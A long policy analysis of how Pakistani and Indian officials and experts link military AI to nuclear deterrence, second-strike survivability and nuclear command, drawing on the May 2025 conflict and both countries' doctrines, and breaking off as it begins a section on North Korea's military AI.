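Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, told a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025 that in the recent conflict one nuclear-armed state had, for the first time, used autonomous loitering munitions and fast "dual-capable" cruise missiles against another. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. A dual-capable missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Asif presented both as a sign of the dangers AI can pose. His remarks come from the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on Artificial intelligence and international peace*. The official press summary, the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, has nearly the same sentence about the weapons, so the transcript is probably reliable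 on this point. The date is from a post by Pakistan's UN mission that appears in The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability* (2025).

Asif drew three lessons. AI makes force easier to use, both politically and in practice. It leaves less time for decisions and therefore for diplomacy. It also mixes cyber attacks, physical attacks and propaganda in ways that are hard to predict. None of these lessons is about whether Pakistan's nuclear weapons would survive an attack. He came closest to that subject when he asked states to communicate about the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons and to prevent, in the wording of Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*, "destabilising use, and pre-emptive incentives". A pre-emptive incentive is a reason to strike first, so he may have been thinking of a disarming attack, but he didn't say whose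 weapons were in danger.

Other Pakistani diplomats have said similar things. *At UN, Pakistan highlights India's new threats to strike again*, a report by the state news agency APP, says Ambassador Bilal Ahmad told the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 10 October 2025 that India had used dual-capable missiles, autonomous loitering munitions and fighter aircraft against Pakistan. In a statement to the same committee that year, Pakistan called military AI "a present and urgent challenge" that could speed up decisions beyond human control. At the UN Disarmament Commission, Pakistan spoke of AI's benefits for armed forces as well as its risks. Pakistan's written submission on military AI, made in response to a General Assembly resolution, lists surveillance, command and decision support among the uses that could transform warfare. Another Pakistani statement refers to a formal paper,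 CD/2450, on which UN bodies should handle military AI.

The most revealing official text is a speech by General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee. He gave it in Islamabad on 22 April 2025, at a conference of the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS), a Pakistani think tank. CISS's proceedings, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, misprint the year as 2024, but Dawn (2025) reported the speech the next morning. That same day, 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, an attack that led to the fighting in May. The speech therefore shows what worried a senior Pakistani commander just before the fighting.

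General Mirza said that advances in surveillance and reconnaissance were eroding the secrecy around nuclear forces, "increasing the risk of preemptive strikes and undermining second-strike assurances". He added that AI, quantum computing and cyber warfare put nuclear command, control and communications at unprecedented risk. These remarks were about the world in general. When he turned to South Asia, he listed India's missile defences, missile submarines, intercontinental missile tests and growing conventional advantage, but did not mention AI. Xia Liping of Tongji University, a Chinese speaker at the same conference, was more direct about his own country's rival, saying that American strike forces equipped with AI were degrading China's second-strike capability. According to Dawn, General Mirza's main request was for India to join Pakistan in measures to reduce nuclear risks, which India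 has repeatedly declined to do, citing China as its primary threat.

A year later, in June 2026, SIPRI reported that India may have begun to deploy warheads. ARY News' *Pakistan not surprised by India's nuclear warhead deployment* (2026) quotes the response of Pakistan's Foreign Office spokesman, Tahir Andrabi. He named as concerns India's growing fleet of missile submarines, its long-range missiles and its practice of keeping missiles in sealed canisters, which can shorten launch time. He also said that Pakistan would not try to match India warhead for warhead. He did not mention AI, which suggests that it was not near the top of Pakistan's list of fears.

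Pakistan's first national AI policy, from July 2025, is even weaker evidence. Asif summarizes it as having six pillars, including infrastructure, public awareness and international partnerships, and aiming to train a million people. *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan* (Mirza and Mujahid, 2025) found that an earlier draft did not contain the word "military". (This Mirza is Muhammad Nadeem Mirza, a political scientist in Islamabad, not the general.) Mirza and Mujahid found more military content in the 2022 National Security Policy, which promises to use new technologies for battlefield awareness, networked forces and electronic warfare.

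### From Indian AI to a disarming strike

State-linked experts draw a link between Indian AI and Pakistan's nuclear missiles that officials leave out. CISS is close to the state. Its director is a retired ambassador, the country's top general opened its conference, and an adviser from the Strategic Plans Division, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, spoke there. The CISS volume's executive summary describes India's use of AI in its forces, with American help, as "a serious challenge to Pakistan's strategic balance" and warns that the growing asymmetry could destabilise deterrence in the region.

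*AI Integration in Indian Military* (Khurshid and Zaman, 2024), published in the journal of Pakistan's National Defence University, states the concern most directly. Khurshid and Zaman write that Pakistan protects its nuclear weapons by hiding and moving them. They argue that Indian AI would complicate a Pakistani second strike, so Pakistan would have to buy stronger air defences or mobile launchers that are harder to detect. Faster and more autonomous Indian weapons would also leave Pakistan less time to react, and in a crisis between neighbours who distrust each other, a mistake could set off a pre-emptive attack.

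The argument is weakest on how AI would help India find Pakistan's missiles. Khurshid and Zaman attribute the danger to AI in India's "atomic weapon system", but putting AI in a nuclear missile would not help India locate a Pakistani mobile launcher. Using AI to analyse satellite and drone images might. Mirza and Mujahid offer a more relevant example when they write that India has placed 140 AI-based surveillance systems, with cameras, sensors and drones, along its borders with Pakistan and China. Those would help catch infiltrators, but a camera on the border can't see a missile garrison far inside Pakistan. They also claim, without citing a source, that drone swarms the Indian army received in 2023 can attack nuclear delivery vehicles in particular.

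Zafar Khan, who directs a think tank in Quetta, argued at the CISS conference that AI could make India more confident about attacking and more tempted to strike pre-emptively, and could support its pursuit of regional dominance. As evidence that Indian thinking was already moving this way, he cited Subrahmanyam Jaishankar and Shivshankar Menon, two senior Indian figures who, by his account, had allowed that a first strike might sometimes be necessary. Neither remark, as he reports it, concerned AI. He shows that some influential Indians have questioned no first use, but the suggestion that AI would push them further is his own.

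Rabia Akhtar, a dean at the University of Lahore, says in *Stability under Pressure* (2026), a memo for the French institute Ifri, that Pakistan's modernisation is less about a larger arsenal than about survivability and redundancy. Survivability means that weapons live through an attack, which Pakistan pursues with missile trucks, dispersal, concealment and sturdier command links. Redundancy means having several kinds of weapon, so that losing one does not end the threat of retaliation. Pakistan already has the Ra'ad II, an air-launched cruise missile with a range of 600 kilometres, and is developing the Babur-3 for submarines. Akhtar accepts that a crisis becomes less stable if either side fears a disarming strike.

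AI is a small part of her argument. She lists AI-enabled surveillance alongside drones, precision strike, missile defence, cyber attack and manipulated information. She cites Indian missile defence and precision weapons as reasons Pakistan must work harder to preserve its second-strike capability. She discusses AI separately, as one of the technologies that will make crises faster and harder to interpret.

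### How large is the gap with India?

Pakistani writers acknowledge that their country lags behind India in AI. Khurshid and Zaman blame the gap in military AI on a poor economy, a weak research culture and leaders who grasped the importance of AI later than India's did. They also complain that Pakistan has published no policy on AI in defence and discloses few projects. Mirza and Mujahid cite a ranking of countries by AI capacity that puts India tenth and Pakistan 76th. They fear that India, the world's fifth-largest economy, could exhaust Pakistan by drawing it into an expensive race.

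Their spending figures are less well supported. They write that India announced an investment of $1.25 billion in AI projects in 2024 and intends to raise it to $5.1 billion by 2027. This appears in a passage about India's military modernisation, so readers would assume the money is for defence. But the headlines of the two news reports they cite refer to AI projects and AI spending in general, without mentioning defence. The two figures also don't seem to measure the same thing. According to one headline, India's AI spending will triple to $5 billion by 2027, which implies a starting point of about $1.7 billion, not $1.25 billion.

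For comparison, Mirza and Mujahid report that a Pakistani robotics centre founded in 2018, with 11 laboratories, cost $1.67 million. The Indian figure for 2024 is about 750 times larger, but it covers a national programme rather than a single research centre. India surely spends far more on AI than Pakistan does, though these figures don't show how much more, or how much either country spends on finding the other's missiles.

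Not all the experts at the CISS conference were alarmed. Naeem Salik, who heads another Islamabad institute, said that new technologies often take 15 to 25 years to become usable, cost too much to buy in quantity and perform worse in war than in demonstrations. He also raised the distance from the AI frontier, saying that the United States and China have the largest and best collections of data and are unlikely to share them. Zafar Khan doubted his own worst case. He said that India's attempt at a pre-emptive strike on Balakot in 2019 had failed despite its conventional superiority, and that every technology leads to a counter-technology. He thought AI might even favour the defender.

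### The fighting of May 2025

India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, for the killings at Pahalgam. On the night of 6 May, India began striking what it called terrorist infrastructure in Pakistan. The exchange grew to include missiles, drones and artillery, and on 10 May Pakistan launched a larger operation against Indian bases. A ceasefire followed the same day, with American mediation. Akhtar reports almost 70 deaths and calls the conflict the worst fighting between the two countries in nearly three decades.

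Mirza and Mujahid give a detailed but partisan account of the weapons used. Indian and Pakistani fighters fired long-range missiles at each other without crossing the border. Pakistan claims to have shot down six Indian aircraft, including three French-built Rafales, and an Indian general later admitted losses. India then relied more on drones and long-range missiles, including the BrahMos cruise missile and Israeli loitering munitions such as the Harop and Harpy. Pakistan fired Fatah-I and Fatah-II missiles and, by one estimate they cite, sent 400 to 500 drones into India. Both sides also used drones as bait, because an air-defence battery that switches on its radar to track a drone reveals its position and exposes itself to attack.

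They also write that it was the first time two states had effectively used AI against each other. The evidence they offer is thin:

- They describe the Rafale as full of AI, but the equipment they list is a helmet display, missiles and a jamming system.
- They say that AI-enabled radars "may have" guided anti-aircraft guns.
- They repeat a belief that Pakistan used an AI programme for electronic warfare, and do not say whose belief it is.

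The armed forces may well have used more AI than outsiders know. But a drone can home in on a radar signal without machine learning, so the word "autonomous" in Asif's speech doesn't prove that they used AI.

The case that AI affected the flow of information is stronger. Akhtar writes that doctored images, deepfakes and other AI-aided falsehoods made events harder to verify. Rumours spread of attacks on nuclear sites and of a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that would decide on nuclear use. Akhtar says the Authority did not meet, and interprets this as deliberate restraint. Such false reports could frighten the other side's leaders even if no weapon or command post used AI.

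The two governments took different lessons from the fighting. On 12 May Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India would answer terrorist attacks on its own terms, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail", and would not distinguish between terrorists and the governments that back them. He seems to have concluded that India can strike a nuclear-armed neighbour and stop before the conflict turns nuclear. Akhtar calls this an attempt to shift the burden of escalation onto Pakistan. In her view deterrence worked because it prevented a general war, but Pakistan now needs stronger conventional forces so that it can answer limited attacks without making nuclear threats.

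Pakistan acted on that view in August 2025, when it announced the Army Rocket Force Command, a separate command for conventional missiles. According to Akhtar, it is meant to give leaders options between diplomacy and nuclear escalation, and to separate conventional missiles more clearly from nuclear ones. In May 2026 Pakistan tested another missile in the Fatah series, the Fatah-IV cruise missile. A separate command will reassure India only if India can tell which command a launcher belongs to. An Indian officer tracking a missile on radar might have only minutes to guess whether its warhead was nuclear.

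### Full spectrum deterrence in doubt

Full spectrum deterrence is Pakistan's policy of relying on nuclear weapons to deter attack at every level, including limited conventional war. Akhtar describes it as a range of tactical, operational and strategic nuclear options that cover all Indian territory. It includes weapons for use against an invading army and against distant cities. General Mirza reaffirmed the policy in his speech and added that Pakistan keeps it within "credible minimum deterrence", meaning no more weapons than deterrence requires.

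Events the following month cast doubt on this policy. Tasleem (2026) argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* that the policy's promise was "huge but false". Nuclear weapons did not stop India from striking deep inside Pakistan. They also made it harder for Pakistan to respond, because India might have mistaken any conventional missile for the start of a nuclear attack.

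Sadia Tasleem finds signs that the leadership has noticed. In May 2026 Islamabad celebrated the first anniversary of the fighting with posters of commanders and conventional weapons, but no nuclear missiles. The anniversary of the 1998 nuclear tests, later the same month, passed almost unmarked. She connects this with higher defence spending and the new rocket command. She also gives a domestic reason which, if correct, makes the displays a poor guide to nuclear strategy. The army was recovering from a crisis of legitimacy, and a conventional success does more for its image than a bomb that scientists built and a civilian government decided to test.

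Akhtar and Tasleem agree on most of the facts but disagree about what full spectrum deterrence was supposed to do. Akhtar says that deterrence worked "at the level at which it was designed to work", meaning that it prevented a general war. But she also writes that the policy is useful because it shows India that Pakistan can deter threats from limited incursions upwards. By that standard, deterrence failed when India struck, and Tasleem has the stronger argument. Akhtar in effect concedes this by recommending more conventional strength.

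Both of them can explain what went wrong without reference to AI. India had missiles that could reach Pakistani air bases and a government willing to fire them. Even if those missiles had all used guidance technology from 2005, Pakistan would still have had to work out how to answer a limited attack without starting a nuclear war.

### Is AI the problem?

The strongest parts of the Pakistani case depend on older technologies: satellites, drones, fast missiles and missile defences. AI could help India use them more effectively, but it can't find a launcher that no sensor has detected. Akhtar cites a 2019 article on India's "counterforce temptations", so the fear of an Indian disarming strike is older than the recent surge in AI. Pakistan's stated reason for its most notable new nuclear missile, the Ababeel, which can carry several warheads, is also missile defence rather than AI.

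Some Pakistani writers make the separation harder by using the term "AI" loosely. Khurshid and Zaman count missiles with several warheads, and missiles that steer themselves in the last part of their flight, as progress in AI. Citing a 2016 article, they also count an automated system that lets commanders track all strategic weapons. By this definition almost any modern weapon contains AI, so a warning about Indian AI is hard to distinguish from one about Indian weapons in general.

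Sahar Khan, an independent analyst formerly at the Stimson Center in Washington, agrees that AI is not running nuclear launch systems in South Asia, but thinks its use in conventional forces is dangerous. Khan (2026) writes in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that AI "only has to change perceptions of survivability". If Pakistani commanders believed that India could track their missile units, they might feel pressure to act before losing them. An Indian system whose abilities they overestimated could therefore be as dangerous as one that worked well.

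She describes several ways a conventional clash could escalate. Automated air defences and AI-assisted targeting may leave officers only seconds to check a warning. People tend to trust a machine's output, a habit known as automation bias, and an enemy can exploit it with false signals. It may be unclear who sent a drone, especially if militants could have launched it. A cyber attack on ordinary military communications might look like an attack on nuclear command if the two share equipment.

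The fighting in May offers some support for this, though AI is not essential to it. Pakistan says it hit storage sites for BrahMos missiles at Beas and Nagrota. The BrahMos is presumably the fast, dual-capable missile in Asif's speech. If both statements are true, Pakistan attacked weapons that it believes can carry nuclear warheads during a conventional exchange. India could have taken that for the start of an attempt to disarm it. Evidently it did not, and the fighting stopped the same day. More automation would leave less time to judge what an attack is meant to do.

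Her remedies are small enough to be practical. India and Pakistan could each confirm that people will keep control of nuclear launches, which neither has opposed. They could set up a hotline for drone incidents, to ask quickly whose drone had crossed the border and what it was doing. When a warning is unclear, air-defence crews could follow a "pause-and-verify" rule and get a second confirmation before engaging more targets. The two governments could also agree informally not to hack systems close to nuclear command. Pakistan's record of rejected proposals suggests that even this would be difficult, but each side could adopt a pause-and-verify rule alone.

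Khan proposes mechanisms but does not show that Pakistani leaders have come to doubt that their weapons would survive. If Akhtar is right that the National Command Authority never met, the leaders apparently felt no great pressure to use or move nuclear weapons in May 2025. They might feel more pressure in a longer war, or after several years of Indian progress.

### Pakistan and the four-part test

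A Pakistani defence minister, a serving general and several diplomats have explicitly named AI as a concern in public, and two of them used Indian weapons as their example.

It is less clear that officials link AI to the survival or command of nuclear weapons. General Mirza linked it to nuclear command and described better surveillance as a threat to retaliation, but he was speaking of nuclear-armed states in general. Asif's phrase about pre-emptive incentives suggests a similar concern but doesn't state it. The full claim that Indian AI endangers Pakistan's second strike comes from Khurshid and Zaman and, in vaguer terms, from the CISS volume, rather than from officials.

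Pakistani officials have said even less on record about their own country's lag. Asif told the Security Council that technological disparities were deepening and that developing countries needed access to AI. General Mirza complained of a conventional gap with India. Neither said that Pakistan was behind India in AI and less safe as a result. State-linked authors do say that Pakistan's lag in AI makes it less safe, and they nearly always mean its lag behind India. They mention the United States mainly as a country that helps India, and China as a supplier of Pakistan's own drones and missiles.

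Pakistan has changed its conventional forces partly because of AI. The air force opened an AI centre in 2020, and the army opened a centre for emerging technologies in 2022. In February 2026 the air force held an exercise, Golden Eagle, in which crewed aircraft worked with strike drones in AI-enabled networks. Khan writes that the army is investing in AI-enabled surveillance, cyber capabilities and drones mainly to counter India's technological advantage. Pakistan's nuclear forces have also gained more mobile launchers, a missile with several warheads and plans for a missile at sea, but its officials and experts attribute these changes to India's missile defence, precision weapons and willingness to use force. No official has publicly justified a Pakistani nuclear weapon as a response to Indian AI.

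## India's official silence on AI and nuclear weapons

Indian officials talk about military AI at least as often as Pakistani officials do. Since 2018 they have set up a council and an agency for it and started well over a hundred projects. But they hardly ever mention it in connection with nuclear weapons, and India's published nuclear doctrine long predates the current wave of AI.

### The doctrine of 2003

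India's nuclear doctrine fits on a single page, which the Prime Minister's Office (2003) released on 4 January 2003 after a meeting of the cabinet's security committee. India would maintain a "credible minimum deterrent" and use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, which would be "massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage". The one exception to this no-first-use policy is a major attack with biological or chemical weapons.

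According to the same page, only the Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, can authorise nuclear use. The Executive Council, under the national security adviser, advises it and carries out its orders. The commander-in-chief of the Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons. The committee also approved "alternate chains of command for retaliatory nuclear strikes in all eventualities", but did not describe them. These alternate chains would matter most if an attack killed the political leaders, which is also when a government might be most tempted to automate retaliation.

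Indian planners worried about surviving a first strike well before AI could have contributed to one. An earlier draft of the doctrine, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, required forces and command systems that could withstand a surprise attack and repeated attempts to wear them down. It gave launch authority to the prime minister or "designated successor(s)".

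### What the AI documents leave out

In May 2018 Nirmala Sitharaman, then India's defence minister, told a workshop that she would place "cyber, nuclear and space" high on the agenda of a new task force on military AI, according to Business Standard's *Use of AI in defence forces a key challenge*. She did not say whether "nuclear" meant weapons, command systems or power stations. The task force, led by the chairman of the Tata Sons conglomerate, reported the next month. It suggested using AI in aviation, naval, land, cyber, nuclear and biological warfare, but Saalman found no detail on the nuclear uses.

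After that, the subject almost disappears from the main official documents on military AI. In 2020, HQ Integrated Defence Staff, the three services' joint headquarters, published the *Primer on Artificial Intelligence for Armed Forces*, a guide for officers that runs to more than 50 pages. It covers target recognition, border patrols by drone, mine clearance, logistics, surgery, accounting and public relations, where AI could serve as a "virtual editor". It mentions nuclear warfare only where it repeats the task force's list.

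In July 2022 the defence ministry launched 75 military AI products and had more than 100 other projects under way, according to the website of Rajnath Singh, the defence minister at the time. That month the ministry's Department of Defence Production published a report on AI in defence that covers topics from autonomous weapons to supply chains. Saalman points out that it does not contain the word "nuclear". The joint headquarters has since written a policy paper on military AI. Bose's review of that paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, lists decision-making, cyber security, logistics and maintenance among the benefits the headquarters expects.

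Secrecy is the obvious explanation for the omission, but the division of work within the government may also have contributed. The Department of Defence Production handles equipment manufacturing, while the Strategic Forces Command runs the nuclear forces. The department would have little reason to include nuclear command in a catalogue of AI projects, even if another part of the government was working on AI for that purpose. The 2018 task force had a wider remit, which may be why its list was longer.

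### What Saalman found in the equipment

Saalman compared India with China and the United States on nuclear policy, the international rules each supports, and weapons. For the first two, she drew on official papers. The United States had published by far the most on AI and nuclear weapons, China much less, and India hardly anything. For weapons, she used unofficial reports, which she grouped by what AI is used for, such as manufacturing, reconnaissance or surveillance.

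She also writes that Indian envoys to the United Nations showed "a concerted refusal to engage" on AI and nuclear issues. This claim is based on interviews from 2018, when few governments had much to say on the subject. Her other evidence is more recent. Reports from AI summits that India led used to mention lessons from nuclear disarmament, but much of this coverage is no longer online. Someone may have removed it deliberately, though government web pages also disappear through neglect.

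The table shows the main uses of AI she lists and how closely each relates to India's nuclear forces.

| Reported or possible use of AI | Connection to nuclear forces |
|---|---|
| Designing and making Agni and Prithvi missiles | Direct, but limited to production |
| Processing images from Rafale jets | The jets can carry nuclear weapons; the AI assists reconnaissance |
| Monitoring engines, power and damage on new warships | Direct if the navy installs it on missile submarines |
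| Indrajaal, an anti-drone system | Could guard nuclear sites |
| Ghatak, a stealthy combat drone under development | No announced nuclear role |
| Underwater drones | Might track other countries' submarines or act as decoys |
| Computer chips and fusion research | Might one day help to model nuclear explosions |

Missile production is the use of AI most clearly linked to nuclear weapons. In February 2025 the director of India's missile development laboratory said the laboratory was using AI to streamline production. Software can analyse data on materials, aerodynamics and propulsion to predict how a missile will perform and to find flaws. Saalman's source for this is a defence news site, not an official release. She also counts the Akash among the missiles that carry nuclear warheads, although it is an anti-aircraft missile that analysts do not usually include in India's nuclear arsenal.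 Better manufacturing could give India more missiles or more reliable ones, but it would not make them harder to find.

Her evidence on aircraft is weaker. She writes that India's Rafales have a French AI accelerator that processes images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. But the article she cites, from November 2024, appears from its headline to be about an upgrade, and India received the last of these jets in 2022. India may have bought the upgrade since, but she doesn't show that it did. She infers that India's older Mirage 2000s may have some AI because France has added it to its own Mirages.

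The warship system combines data on propulsion, electrical power and damage so that crews can repair equipment before it fails. It could matter for deterrence if it shortened repairs and so helped India to keep one of its three missile submarines always at sea. Saalman says only that the navy is thought to be adopting the system for new ships, "including nuclear vessels".

Her list includes no AI systems for detecting a nuclear attack or deciding how to respond to one. She judges that India's advances in AI-related weapons are "not strongly nuclear-related", though some could have nuclear uses later.

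### Borders, terrorism and China

Most Indian military AI has more everyday purposes. The uncrewed systems in the official releases Saalman surveyed are meant to guard the borders, counter terrorism and drug smuggling, and help after natural disasters. Khan also lists automated air defences and AI-assisted surveillance, which the Indian forces are linking into a single network. A council under the defence minister sets the direction, and an agency in the defence ministry promotes individual projects.

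Pakistan is the main reason for the work on infiltration and terrorism, but Indian officials measure their progress in AI against China. At the 2018 workshop, a senior defence ministry official, Ajay Kumar, cited China's plan to become the world's leading AI power by 2030. The 2020 guide for officers cites the same plan at the start of its conclusion. Shaw (2026), writing for the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies, an institute close to the armed forces, names both rivals, citing China's "intelligentised" army on the northern frontier and "hybrid threats" (a mix of military and covert pressure) from the west.

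Officials have admitted that India is behind. The HQ Integrated Defence Staff guide quotes Chitra Rajgopal, a senior defence scientist, as saying in 2019 that India's neighbours "have gone far ahead in the field of AI". She didn't name them, but she almost certainly meant mainly China. In the foreword, Vice Admiral R. Hari Kumar wrote that some potential adversaries had already invested heavily, so India had a "pressing requirement" to prepare for wars in which AI dominates. The guide ends by warning that a country that neglects AI now risks losing a future war, but it doesn't suggest that this loss might involve nuclear weapons.

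The guide also acknowledges that in 2020 the forces had limited network connections, too few trained people and too little digitised data. Buying equipment took so long that an AI system could be obsolete before it arrived. More recent writers describe similar problems. Vikramaditya (2026), a naval captain, writes of India's "structural lacunae" in military AI, and DRAS, an Indian defence research site, describes a "capability-integration gap". By this account, India has the engineers, but its institutions struggle to put their work to military use, a problem that a better model from abroad would not solve.

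### Sovereign AI and the fear of falling behind

India's leaders have continued to talk about catching up. When Rajnath Singh launched the 75 products in 2022, he said the forces needed AI in time "so that we are not left behind the technological curve", according to the Delhi Policy Group, a think tank. In 2026 military leaders talked more about speed and about control of their own technology.

General Raja Subramani, the chief of defence staff, gave the broadest of these speeches on 27 November 2026. Prokerala's *CDS General Raja Subramani unveils India's blueprint for future warfare* (2026) reports that he said three things were reshaping the battlefield: faster decisions, the rise of AI, and the growing importance of autonomous systems, space, electronic warfare and "cognitive warfare". Drawing on the fighting of May 2025, he argued that India should shift from planning around individual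 ships, tanks and aircraft to planning around systems that work together. His argument concerns conventional war, although faster decisions would also affect a nuclear crisis.

Sovereign AI is AI that a country builds and controls itself, so that no foreign supplier can withdraw or tamper with it. It was discussed at a military seminar in Pune that month, according to Prokerala's *Air Marshal Tejinder Singh stresses AI-linked operational preparedness* (2026). In October the joint headquarters had signed an agreement with Sarvam, an Indian AI company. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) says the partners aim to build "secure, sovereign and scalable" AI for uses including research, training and decision support.

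The armed forces had already given a reason for wanting this in the 2020 guide. They warned that hostile states or dishonest vendors could hide trapdoors in commercial software, and that the damage could be as severe as that of actual combat. The same worry would apply even more strongly to nuclear command, but the guide does not make that connection. A force that insists on Indian models, however, will probably have to accept weaker ones than it could download from China or rent from the United States.

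Deterrence does come up in one of these speeches. At the commissioning of a naval ship in July 2026, Air Chief Marshal A.P. Singh, the head of the air force, said that delays in buying equipment weaken deterrence. Dilawar Singh's *Technology Delayed Is Technology Denied* (2026) treats the remark as the outline of a new defence doctrine. But the air chief was complaining about India's own slow procurement, not China's lead in AI. He spoke about AI itself the following month, and webindia123's *IAF turning to predictive AI and digital twins* (2026) reports that the air force is using predictive software and virtual models to forecast events and improve its decisions.

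Sujan Chinoy, an Indian strategic expert, came closer to the nuclear question at a defence forum in Beijing in September 2026. He warned that AI leaves less time for decisions and creates new vulnerabilities, and he called for urgent global norms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026). He was warning about the technology and did not admit to any weakness on India's part.

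In the speeches described here, no Indian minister or commander says that India's lag behind China in AI endangers its nuclear deterrent. These are only a few of the many such speeches from 2025 and 2026, and others may have gone further.

### The debate among Indian experts

Retired officers and academics have discussed AI and nuclear weapons more openly than the government has. In May 2023 Prakash Menon, a retired lieutenant general, proposed in the online newspaper The Print that India declare it will not use AI to launch nuclear weapons autonomously. According to Saalman, retired military experts have generally recommended human oversight, openness and confidence-building measures, while academics have focused on the risk of escalation.

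India would give up little by making a declaration like Menon's, because its 2003 doctrine already requires civilian political leaders to authorise any nuclear use, which rules out leaving the decision to a machine. The declaration would be most useful if it also covered the secret alternate chains of command. Even then, AI could still influence the decision, for example by judging whether an attack was under way or by recommending targets.

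Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat work at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank that organises India's main annual foreign-policy conference with the foreign ministry. They examined the escalation risks in a May 2025 policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and again in ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). They think AI could benefit nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by processing information more accurately, which could improve early warning and reduce false alarms. But they warn that as decisions speed up and human oversight shrinks, leaders are more likely to misread an opponent and may see an advantage in striking first.

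Patil and Rawat think India is unlikely to automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because its politicians keep firm control of the weapons. They add that the country's defence AI is still "at a nascent stage". They conclude from the apparent lack of plans for automation that India is behaving responsibly. This is too generous, since a country without the technology would have no plans either. India's restraint will be easier to judge once its armed forces have AI that they trust with other important decisions.

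The two authors also argue that India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity" while other nuclear-armed states adopt AI. They want India to upgrade its nuclear command to make it more resilient and preserve a credible second-strike capability. Of the Indian arguments described here, this one most clearly links AI to the survival of the deterrent. But they present the upgrade as a way to keep pace with changes abroad, and do not claim that Chinese AI can already find or disable India's weapons.

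### Does no first use leave India more exposed?

India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its doctrine depends on being able to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond. AI would weaken that ability if it helped an opponent find India's launchers and submarines. Unlike Pakistan, India has given up the threat of using its weapons before it loses them.

India's doctrine also promises that its retaliation will be "massive". If, for illustration, China could destroy 80% of India's 190 warheads in a first strike, India would have 38 left. If AI raised the share to 95%, it would have nine or ten. Ten warheads could still destroy several cities, which may be enough to deter anyone, but it is doubtful whether India could retaliate massively with so few, particularly if missile defences stopped some of them. An improvement in China's ability to find weapons could therefore undermine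 India's stated policy well before it made a disarming strike possible.

Read literally, India's doctrine allows a nuclear response to nuclear, biological and chemical attacks but not to a conventional attack, even one that destroyed Indian nuclear missiles with precise, AI-guided weapons. An attacker could not be confident that India would keep to the letter of its no-first-use pledge in that case, and this doubt helps deterrence by weakening the pledge. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Militarisation of AI and Evolving Nuclear Doctrines in South Asia* quotes Rajnath Singh as saying that what happens to no first use in future "depends on the circumstances".

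China is the opponent most likely to have such abilities. Saalman reports that in 2022 China fitted AI to an Earth observation satellite, which identified small objects with 95% precision. She also reports that another Chinese satellite with AI tracked an American aircraft carrier. Neither example shows that China could follow an Indian missile truck, which is much smaller than a carrier and easier to hide. China has also pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and repeated the pledge in two policy papers in 2025. Indian planners would have little reason to fear a Chinese first strike if they believed that pledge, but military planners rarely rely on a rival's promise when their country's survival is at risk.

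On the other hand, India's no-first-use policy relieves it of much of the pressure to automate. A state that plans to fire its missiles before incoming warheads land has only minutes to detect the attack, check the warning and decide. India can wait until explosions confirm the attack, and a surviving submarine could retaliate hours or days later. India therefore has less need for software that speeds up warning or decisions, and more need for sturdy communications and well-hidden weapons.

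This advantage lasts only as long as India's leaders believe that enough weapons would survive. Otherwise, they would have reason to launch as soon as they detected an attack, and would want faster warning and perhaps automation to do so. The doctrine might not rule out such a launch, because it permits retaliation "against a nuclear attack on Indian territory" without specifying whether missiles still in flight count as an attack. No first use thus makes India more exposed to an AI-aided first strike, but it also reduces the pressure to automate unless the threat to the arsenal becomes serious enough.

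### India and the four-part test

Indian ministers, commanders and official documents name AI constantly.

Indian officials seldom connect AI to nuclear weapons. Nirmala Sitharaman, then defence minister, and a government task force on AI both did so briefly in 2018, but neither said anything specific about how AI might affect the survival of nuclear forces, their ability to penetrate defences, or their command. Patil and Rawat connect AI to nuclear command and second-strike capability, but they do so as experts, not on the government's behalf.

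Indian officials have been more open than Pakistani ones about their country's AI gap. Rajgopal said that India's neighbours were far ahead, and the joint headquarters printed the remark in a guide for its officers. These officials are concerned about the gap with China, a regional rival and one of the two leaders in AI, and they warn of defeat in a future war. They do not say that the gap could leave India unable to retaliate.

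India has created institutions, bought drones and signed up an Indian AI company, mainly for its conventional forces. Its nuclear forces are changing too, with a third missile submarine and a missile that carries several warheads, but there is no public sign that AI is the reason for either. However, India is so secretive about its submarines that its silence on AI is only weak evidence that it is not worried about it.

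## North Korea's drive for military AI

Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, has called for military AI at weapons tests, in arms factories and at a party congress. In 2026 state media also began to claim that some missiles that can carry nuclear warheads use AI. India and Pakistan have not said this of their own missiles. Nearly all of this information about North Korea comes from the Korean Central News Agency (KCNA), the state news agency, and independent journalists do not attend the tests. South Korean and Japanese radars can follow a missile's flight, and analysts can study the photographs, but neither method reveals what software a weapon carries.

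### What Kim has said

In March 2025 Kim watched a test of suicide drones and said that unmanned equipment and AI should be "top-prioritized" in modernising the armed forces, according to Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*. He had ordered mass production of such drones the previous November. After another test in September 2025, he told his engineers to rapidly develop "newly-introduced AI technology", as Free Malaysia Today's *North Korea's Kim oversees drone test, orders AI development* reports.

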